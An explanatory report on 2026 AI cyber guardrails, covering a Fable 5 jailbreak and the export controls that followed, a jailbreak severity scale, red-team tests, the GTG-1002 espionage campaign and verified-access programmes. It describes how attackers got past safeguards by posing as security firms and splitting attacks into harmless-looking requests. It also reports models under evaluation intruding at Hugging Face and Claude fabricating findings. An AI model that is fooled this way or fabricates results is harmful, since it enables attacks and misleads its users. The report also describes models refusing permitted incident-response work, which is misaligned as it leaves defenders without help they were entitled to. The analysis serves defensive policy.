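The blogger thezvi defended the trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that Anthropic would not have released either model to the public without broad guardrails, so an unrestricted Mythos 5 was never an option. He also argued that a user who falls back to Opus 4.8 for 5% of queries is still better off than one who has only Opus 4.8. This argument is convincing for ordinary programmers. Penetration testers gain much less, because the blocked queries are the ones that matter for their job, but they are hardly worse off than before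 the release.

### The bypass and the export controls

The public had access to Fable 5 for three days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

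*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. It also gives the fullest account of the government's side. Officials had received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. The Commerce Department issued the directive when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

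Anthropic later confirmed the main facts of the Amazon report. The researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its guardrails. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them.

The government treated the bypass as a matter of national security, but its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the concern. There was a reasonable case for acting fast, even though the flaws the bypass had exposed were minor. Anthropic had relied on its guardrails when it released the model, and it described the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Three days after the release, officials could not be sure that the same method would fail on serious flaws.

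Anthropic thought the directive was a misunderstanding. On 12 June it said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It tested this over the next two weeks and found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work that happened to lie within the safety margin.

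These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because someone might have used it on harder targets. Anthropic's description of the work as routine also fits poorly with its own categories, which put exploit development under high-risk dual use. Fable 5 should have refused this type of task, even though this demonstration did not help attackers.

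Nationality is a poor way to tell attackers from defenders, even if the government was right about the danger. The directive would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 but blocked a foreign hospital. In practice, it also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had already selected, although the reported problem was with the public version's guardrails.

The vetted defenders got their model back first. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

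It came back with a retrained classifier, which Anthropic reports blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the guardrails before and after the change. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

The 99% applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block the next one. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had already found the first version too restrictive. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the extra false positives for programmers added very little security, because an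 attacker could get the same help from Haiku 4.5. The new classifier's main benefit was probably that the government let the model return.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed standard. Anthropic began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

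Anthropic proposes to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
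| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the examples at the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

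Capability gain matters more than the other axes because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a huge number of Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been high, because the attacker would have had a way into a large part of the internet that nobody was defending. A jailbreak that produces the same output today gives no capability gain, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell. It therefore rates CJS-0, however easy and well known the technique is.

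The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had warned in February in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that thresholds for extreme risk are hard to set because capabilities that are advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice.

On this scale, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would probably have rated CJS-0, since weaker models could match everything in the report. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and this rating supports its side. But CNAS had proposed a similar test on 26 June, before Anthropic published its outline, and also gave a low rating to jailbreaks that unlock only what is already available. CNAS's other three axes are how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how many people can obtain it, and whether it still works in long conversations and autonomous tasks. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for the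 last of these, which matters a good deal for hacking because a real attack takes many steps.

The emphasis on capability gain has two weaknesses. First, an assessor can only score what someone has already made the model do. If the researchers who first find a jailbreak try it on easy flaws, it will look harmless until someone tries it on hard ones, so a fair score requires deliberate testing on difficult targets. Second, that testing takes time, and nobody outside the companies could have finished it by 12 June.

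The other weakness is that the baseline rises with every release. When one company offers a stronger model with weak guardrails, jailbreaks of other companies' models score lower, because attackers can now get the same help elsewhere. Each low score would be correct, but attackers as a whole could still become much more dangerous without any single jailbreak scoring high enough to show it.

### Narrower blocking in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

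On 1 September, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and changed its rules on finding vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), anyone may now use the new model to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that software companies ship to customers. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of the programs they look after, while attackers often have only the binaries.

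A classifier can apply this rule much more easily than the old one, because it only has to identify which kind of file the user has supplied, not predict what rival models would find. The rule still lets some attackers through, since anyone can download the source code of open-source software. It also blocks some defenders, such as a hospital that wants to check a device it has bought but may have only the binary.

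False positives fell sharply. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the security guardrails intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, than the previous guardrails on Fable 5. Part of the drop came from better classifiers, which triggered less often on plainly defensive work such as patching, and part came from the new policy, which no longer blocks searches for flaws in source code. The published figure doesn't separate the two effects.

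Anthropic also says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. The comparison is apparently with Claude Opus 5, a less capable model whose guardrails trigger less often. A wide margin is compatible with fewer false positives here because Anthropic made the classifier more accurate and moved some tasks out of the blocked categories.

The remaining blocks lower the model's performance even outside security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its guardrails on, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 60.9%. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 complete the security tasks that the guardrails intercepted, which probably explains much of the gap.

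The looser policy does not seem to have made the guardrails easier to break. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 calls to get the model to carry out an offensive task, and could go back and try a new approach whenever the guardrails stopped it. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks about as well as Fable 5.

Outside testing gave better evidence of where the guardrails fail. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known flaws, but never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, the testers hid their goal and split the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and the classifiers let these through. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the critical pieces.

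Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, which is plausible because the flaws were all publicly documented. If so, the marginal uplift was small. The sessions still support the warning from Linder and colleagues about attacks split into harmless-looking requests.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer security blocks than with Fable 5.1. Security blocks would be at about 16% of their level under Fable 5 (0.4 × 0.4) if this drop and the previous one were measured the same way, but the earlier figure covers only Claude Code, while the new one also covers Anthropic's chat service and office assistant. Anthropic says the guardrails are as robust as before. The number of blocks can't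 confirm this, because it falls both when a classifier blocks fewer defenders and when it misses more attackers.

Fable 5.2 still blocks the most contested tasks, penetration testing and exploit generation, for the general public. In most of Anthropic's own applications, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests automatically, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, developers who connect their own software to the model have to set up this fallback themselves. Without it, an automated defensive tool gets no answer to a blocked request. Security teams that need the blocked capabilities can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

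## A disguised attacker in 2025 and a refused defender in 2026

In September 2025, nine months before Anthropic released Fable 5, hackers used the company's models to break into other organisations while claiming to be security testers. The guardrails let their requests through, a false negative. In July 2026, Anthropic's models refused much of the work when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in at the company. This was a false positive. Both cases involved real organisations under attack, which no benchmark can offer, but most of the evidence comes from the companies involved.

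### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

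The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands and operate other software. They built a program around it that divided each attack into small technical jobs, gave the jobs to copies of Claude and combined the results. They carried out the attacks mostly with open-source penetration testing tools that anyone can download.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators had to deceive it. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive testing, and they assigned individual jobs without revealing the overall purpose. Anthropic found that each job looked legitimate on its own.

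Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework that split up the attacks was the hardest part of the operation. Once the group had built it, an operator could enter a new target and press a button, so the average effort per target fell with each organisation the group attacked.

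Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in. A human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, and a human spent five to twenty minutes choosing what to keep. Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

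### Detection and its limits

The company attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.)

Speed alone does not identify an attacker, because an honest security firm could also run automated tests at several requests per second. The list of targets was perhaps more suspicious, because a firm testing 30 organisations, some of them government agencies in different countries, would need permission from every one. Someone looking at all the group's accounts together might have noticed the range of targets, which was not visible in any single request.

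Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the rest of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This came too late for the organisations that the group had already broken into, since banning an account does not remove its owner's access to their networks. Claude had extracted data from some of them, and Anthropic found evidence that the hackers had passed their access on to other teams for longer operations.

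Anthropic improved its classifiers after the attack and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The disguise would probably have been much less useful against Fable 5, whose classifiers are supposed to block penetration testing no matter who asks. Splitting the work might still have helped, as it did in Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1.

### What outside researchers doubted

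Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can search for on their own systems. He also thought the techniques were all standard and that defenders could already detect them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

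Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted more detail. She pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks the AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how often humans had to intervene. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* describes similar doubts among other researchers, who had found that AI agents automated attacks little better than decades-old hacking tools.

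These questions are about marginal uplift, which the 80% to 90% figure does not measure. The figure is an estimate of Claude's share of the activity, and it apparently leaves out the work of building the framework. A group can hand most of its work to a model and still gain little if ordinary software would have done the same work. Klein estimated that the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people, which would be a substantial gain, but outsiders cannot check his estimate.

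Claude also made the hackers' work harder at times. Anthropic reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

The doubts are mostly about how much the group gained from Claude. There is less doubt that the guardrails failed, since the company that built them admitted it.

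### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

The intruder at Hugging Face, which turned out to be a set of OpenAI models under evaluation, entered through a malicious dataset. It then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the security team cut off the intruder's network access on 13 July, four and a half days after its first recorded action.

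The team then had to work out what the intruder had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which later analysis put at about 17,600 actions. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the actions had failed, so the team was looking for the minority that had succeeded. At one minute per action, one analyst would have needed about 290 hours to read them all.

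Hugging Face instead gave the job to AI agents, which were to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the providers' guardrails blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the intruder's communications. Hugging Face complained that these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

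Hugging Face first named the models on 27 July, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). They were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to the timeline Forlini quotes. According to noze, Hugging Face said the guardrails treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one.

Anthropic classes incident response and the study of malware as benign uses of Fable 5, so these refusals look like errors even by its own rules. They are also to be expected, given Fable 5's wide safety margin and retrained classifier. The Stack's report on the break-in quotes Anthropic's admission that "a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier", a standard that thousands of working attack commands do not meet.

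There would have been some reason for a classifier to flag this material, because an attacker's agent also works with it. In the 2025 campaign, Claude tested stolen credentials, sorted stolen data and wrote up what the attack had achieved so that the operators could resume it later. A request from that campaign and one from Hugging Face could both have contained exploit code and somebody's password.

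One difference is that a responder asks what an exploit did, while an attacker's agent has to decide what to try next. Another is that GTG-1002's agents connected to other organisations' systems, while Hugging Face's agents read a stored log. A provider could use the commands its model issues as evidence, in addition to the text it receives. This would not catch attackers who connect to the systems themselves and only ask the model to interpret the results.

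### What the open-weight model recovered

Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own computers, so no provider's classifier could block the requests. This also kept the log, and the stolen credentials in it, inside Hugging Face.

The intruder had hidden much of its traffic by cutting data into pieces, compressing it and scrambling it with a key. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to decode it. According to noze, a plain search of the log had found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as the team recovered after reproducing the key. A company may keep using a stolen password if it does not know about the theft, so Hugging Face also replaced other credentials as a precaution.

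The investigation found that the intruder had accessed five datasets containing solutions to two hacking benchmarks. It had also gained the ability to change the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. Customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected.

Hugging Face reports that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. It advises other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it before an incident. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published on the company's site four days after the disclosure, is a practical guide based on that advice.

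The company added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was sending feedback to the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter, telling Fortune that during an active incident defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that Delangue's business is built on open models and that he has opposed restricting them.

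David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, argued from the case that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. This argument is strong for log analysis, since an attacker could have got that help from GLM-5.2. It is much weaker for tasks where the best hosted models are still ahead, such as finding flaws that other models miss.

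### How much time the refusals cost

Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the time the company lost. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, later wrote that the switch to GLM-5.2 had delayed the response, but also gave no figure.

Hugging Face cut off the intruder on the afternoon of 13 July and published its first findings on 16 July. If the team started analyzing the log after cutting off the intruder, the refusals delayed it by less than three days. The delay was probably much shorter, because the team also had to set up GLM-5.2 and complete the analysis in that time.

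The harm also depends on when the delay occurred. If the intruder was already out, the refusals delayed the search for stolen credentials, which is bad but gave the intruder no extra time inside. If the team was still trying to understand a live attack, even an hour's delay could have done serious harm. The published dates do not show which was the case.

Another company might have lost far more. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, and it had the hardware and staff to run a large one at short notice. If a hospital's hosted model had refused to help, its staff would more likely have gone back to reading the log by hand.

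### Whether verified access would have helped

The case also doesn't show whether verified access would have prevented the refusals. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already existed. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security tester's complaint about the new guardrails, dates it to the release of Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring. Hugging Face did not state in its disclosure whether it belonged to the program.

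Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* describes a test suggesting that membership in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program might not have been enough to keep safeguards from blocking defensive work. The testers gave AI models about 80,000 simulated log records from firewalls, computers, web servers and other sources, and asked whether the logs were real or artificial. The models had to investigate them with ordinary command-line tools, much as they would in a real incident. In early trials with Fable, safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts, although the testers' account was in the program. Half of the 20 planned reviews never produced a result, so the testers dropped Fable from the comparison.

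This was a small test of one account with simulated records. Still, Anthropic lists log analysis as benign, and the testers had no live attack commands from a real intruder to submit, so a classifier would probably have rated Hugging Face's requests as more suspicious. According to Scale Labs, the 2024 models in the student defence competition refused none of the requests about reading logs and 18.9% of those about incident response.

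One possible explanation is that verification had not yet loosened Fable's guardrails much. A verified user whose requests still pass through a strict classifier will still run into its false positives.

A different hosted model might have served Hugging Face better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed every planned set of reviews in the Cisco Talos test at all six reasoning settings, although the testers allowed some retries. But *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from a software team to its readers, says both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused the team's security requests. Fable 5 flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for security problems. Hosted models evidently differ in what they refuse, and a company can find out what each will refuse only by testing it on the company's own work.

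### Do refusals burden only defenders?

David Bianco, who wrote the Talos article on Hugging Face's delay, argues that defenders face a "safety penalty" when they rely on hosted models. If a model refuses to take apart a piece of malware, the analyst has to do it by hand, which takes longer. Attackers avoid this penalty, he says, because they can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses, or remove the safety training from one that refuses.

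Bianco thinks refusals used to be worth tolerating because hosted models were so much better than the alternatives. In his view, open-weight models have since closed most of that gap, while the guardrails on the best hosted models have become stricter and block defenders more often.

In a follow-up, Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that*, he says he is not opposed to guardrails but wants the defending organisation to control them, so that its security team can adjust them to the threats it faces and temporarily lift particular ones when authorised. He calls this operational sovereignty. He also worries that an attacker might deliberately derail an investigation that depends on a model with guardrails someone else controls.

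Cisco sells security products and has released its own security model, so it stands to gain if companies stop relying on hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Hugging Face's experience and the Talos test both support the claim that refusals can hurt defenders.

The claim that attackers lose nothing is weaker. GTG-1002 used a hosted model and lost its accounts. Anthropic also warned victims, passed information to the authorities and learned how the framework operated. The group would have avoided all of this by running a model on its own computers, where no provider could have watched or banned it.

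Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher who also works at Cisco, made a similar point about the 2025 campaign. She told CyberScoop that Anthropic and OpenAI have far more resources for detecting attackers than exist for open-source models, so malicious activity on their services was likely to be detected. It seemed so odd to her that a state group would use Claude that she suspected the hackers wanted to be noticed. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better than the tools they had, or easier to use.

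Bianco writes that state-sponsored groups moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them. If so, the bans did keep the best models from these groups. How much that hurts an attacker depends on how far behind the self-hosted models are. Forlini cites a Business Insider report that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when it came out in June. An attacker who switched to it would have given up whatever Fable 5 could do that GLM-5.2 couldn't.

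The same gap determines how much a refusal hurts a defender. When open-weight models are nearly as good as hosted ones, attackers lose little by switching to them, and so do defenders who can run them. When open-weight models are far behind, refusals hurt defenders more but also keep more capability from attackers. Bianco observes that the gap has narrowed, which makes guardrails less useful against attackers but should also make the safety penalty smaller for a well-prepared defender.

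Attackers have an advantage in preparation because they choose when to strike and can set up a model beforehand. A defender may not discover that a model refuses to help until the intruder is already inside. Most defenders also lack Hugging Face's ability to change models during an incident. Having a second model ready would help, but a small organisation may not have the money and staff for it.

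Providers could also reduce the penalty by blocking fewer individual requests and relying more on monitoring and bans. That might have let Hugging Face finish its analysis on a hosted model. But it would also lead to more cases like that of GTG-1002, which broke into several organisations before Anthropic stopped it.

Monitoring also has false positives, and a suspended account would have been worse for Hugging Face than a refused request. A provider would need either a fast way for responders to explain themselves or to know who they were before the incident.

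### How the providers responded

OpenAI responded publicly, although Hugging Face had named only Anthropic's models as refusing. In its account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought Hugging Face into Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for verified defenders, and was helping the company's teams use its models to improve their defences. It encouraged other defenders to apply. OpenAI's own models had caused the break-in, so it had reasons to help Hugging Face that it would not have with most victims.

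Anthropic released Fable 5.1, with its narrower blocking, less than seven weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. It is unclear whether Hugging Face's feedback contributed to the change.

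## OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: fewer restrictions for verified defenders

When a request doesn't show whether its sender is an attacker or a defender, the provider can check the sender instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered this kind of verified access in 2026. The provider makes its most difficult judgement once, when somebody applies, and relies on it for thousands of later requests.

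In May, OpenAI demonstrated the effect with a published vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A user asked for a working proof-of-concept exploit. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a site runs an affected version. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. The user then asked it to test the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 declined, even for the verified defender. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, wrote a program to run the test and tried it on a local server.

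The request for a live test consisted of one sentence and a made-up web address, with nothing to show that the user had permission to attack the site. OpenAI relied on its approval of the account, whose owner had promised to do only authorised work.

A provider can also use what it knows about a user to tighten the guardrails. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

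### From Trusted Access for Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who found OpenAI's announcements about the programme hard to follow, individuals proved their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. At first, approval only loosened the guardrails on general-purpose models.

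GPT-5.4-Cyber, which followed in April, was the first model OpenAI had trained specifically to be permissive on security work, and people had to apply to use it. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the programme's principle that defenders should get broad access, but that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. In practice, OpenAI lets fewer people use its more permissive models.

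OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in two stages. It announced a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure on 7 May, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the full version on 22 June in a post that TestingCatalog reproduces. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* also describes a full version that came after the preview, which explains why The Hacker News (2026) puts the release in June.

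OpenAI had trained the preview mainly to refuse less, while the full version was also better at hacking. The full version scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI initially gave the full version to only about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial.

On 10 August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided trusted access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after its range of security products. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, the model it used to find hundreds of unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. Riley reports that OpenAI rates the new model's hacking ability as Critical, the top level in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber one level lower, at High.

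Three days before releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that the two decisions are consistent, because the policy covers how capable a model is, not who may use it. By November OpenAI was offering a Critical model that it had also trained for exploit development. For a model like that, customer checks have to prevent much of the misuse that refusals prevent in a public model.

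### The August test of advanced requests

OpenAI used its test of advanced attack requests to show what the new tiers changed. GPT-5.5-Cyber's result was between those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard guardrails | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

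Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers, but this made little difference because the model's own refusal training still stopped 98% of the requests. One request was for a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused it in almost the same words with and without the classifiers. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

The classifiers also seem to have added little protection. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2.0% of the requests without them and 1.5% with them, so they stopped only about a quarter of what the refusal training had let through. But these percentages represent a small number of requests, probably including the mildest in the set, and chance may explain part of the difference. Blue probably matters more for ordinary defensive work, such as examining a log full of attack commands.

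GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals also depended on the setting. ExploitBench, one of the harder attack tests, requires a model to turn a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. With Blue access and a limit of 300 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on it than the other models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, even though it had refused 98% of advanced attack requests. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps a controlled exercise on a known flaw looks more legitimate than a bare request for a tool that steals cookies.

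GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model on ExploitBench and on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. The gap on ExploitBench narrowed when both models had 600 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, which leaves more of the target's defences switched off, and on a test of finding new flaws and judging their severity.

The skill results are mixed, but the models differ greatly in how often they respond to requests. A defender whose requests GPT-5.6 Sol already answers would gain little from the specialised model, and OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue. The 95.0% is the share of requests the model responded to, and a response doesn't guarantee a working exploit.

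### Daybreak Blue and Red at the end of November

OpenAI intends Blue for analysing malware, responding to incidents, reviewing code and checking that patches work. Red is for penetration testing, developing exploits and other work that imitates an attacker. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Organisations with Red access need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI set out at the end of November which models each tier loosens.

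| Model | Not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard guardrails | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard guardrails | Standard, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard guardrails | Standard guardrails | Fewer refusals |
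| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Blue is less useful than it was in August, when it loosened the guardrails on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI described as state of the art for security tasks. It does not loosen them on the newest models, so a verified individual has to choose between OpenAI's best model with the same guardrails as everyone else and an older model with fewer. OpenAI said on 5 November that it was extending early access to GPT-6 Astra through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers, but the general terms did not yet reflect this at the end of the month.

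This makes some sense, because approving the wrong person does more harm when the model is more capable. But it also means people with only Blue access will usually be at least one generation behind the organisations with Red access.

An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key, a small device used for logging in. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to get a key. To protect these accounts, it also switches off password logins and ordinary email recovery, so a user who loses every key and recovery code may never get the account back.

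Even after approval, the standard guardrails apply by default. In an organisation, an administrator has to turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and with recent models the user must then select it for the request. This prevents accidents, such as an agent doing ordinary programming with reduced guardrails, but it would hardly slow down someone using a stolen account, who could select Daybreak too.

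### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme for verified defenders had a single level and covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers that replaced it: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individuals can get only Defense Access, including independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards. Organisations submit one application, and Anthropic places them in the highest tier they qualify for.

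Applicants give details about themselves and their organisation so that Anthropic can verify them. They also describe their security work and attest that they have the security controls their tier requires. Anthropic's listed requirements don't include a client's contract or any other proof of permission to test a particular system.

All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.1, whose predecessor Anthropic had limited to a small group in June. Even an individual on the cheapest paid plan can use it once approved, although the tier determines what it will do. OpenAI loosens restrictions for individuals only on its older models, while Anthropic offers approved individuals a stronger model than the public gets but limits the work they can do with it.

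#### Data and logins

Customers normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and accept that people may review its automated warnings. Organisations that already had an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme without data retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

Security teams have good reason to want an exemption from data retention, since the records of a break-in can contain stolen credentials, as Hugging Face's log did. But Anthropic would also need retained data to discover that a verified customer is attacking people, so each exemption takes away some of its ability to review past activity.

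Defense Access customers have until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password, and anyone who copies it can use the account. Until the deadline, the keys expire every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works.

#### Who decides on the top tier

Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for Specialized Access in depth. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for selected partners, move into this tier without a new review for current models. The government may know things about an applicant that Anthropic doesn't, but its involvement also means that a foreign company must now pass a review involving the US government to get the least restricted access. Some of these companies may compete with American ones.

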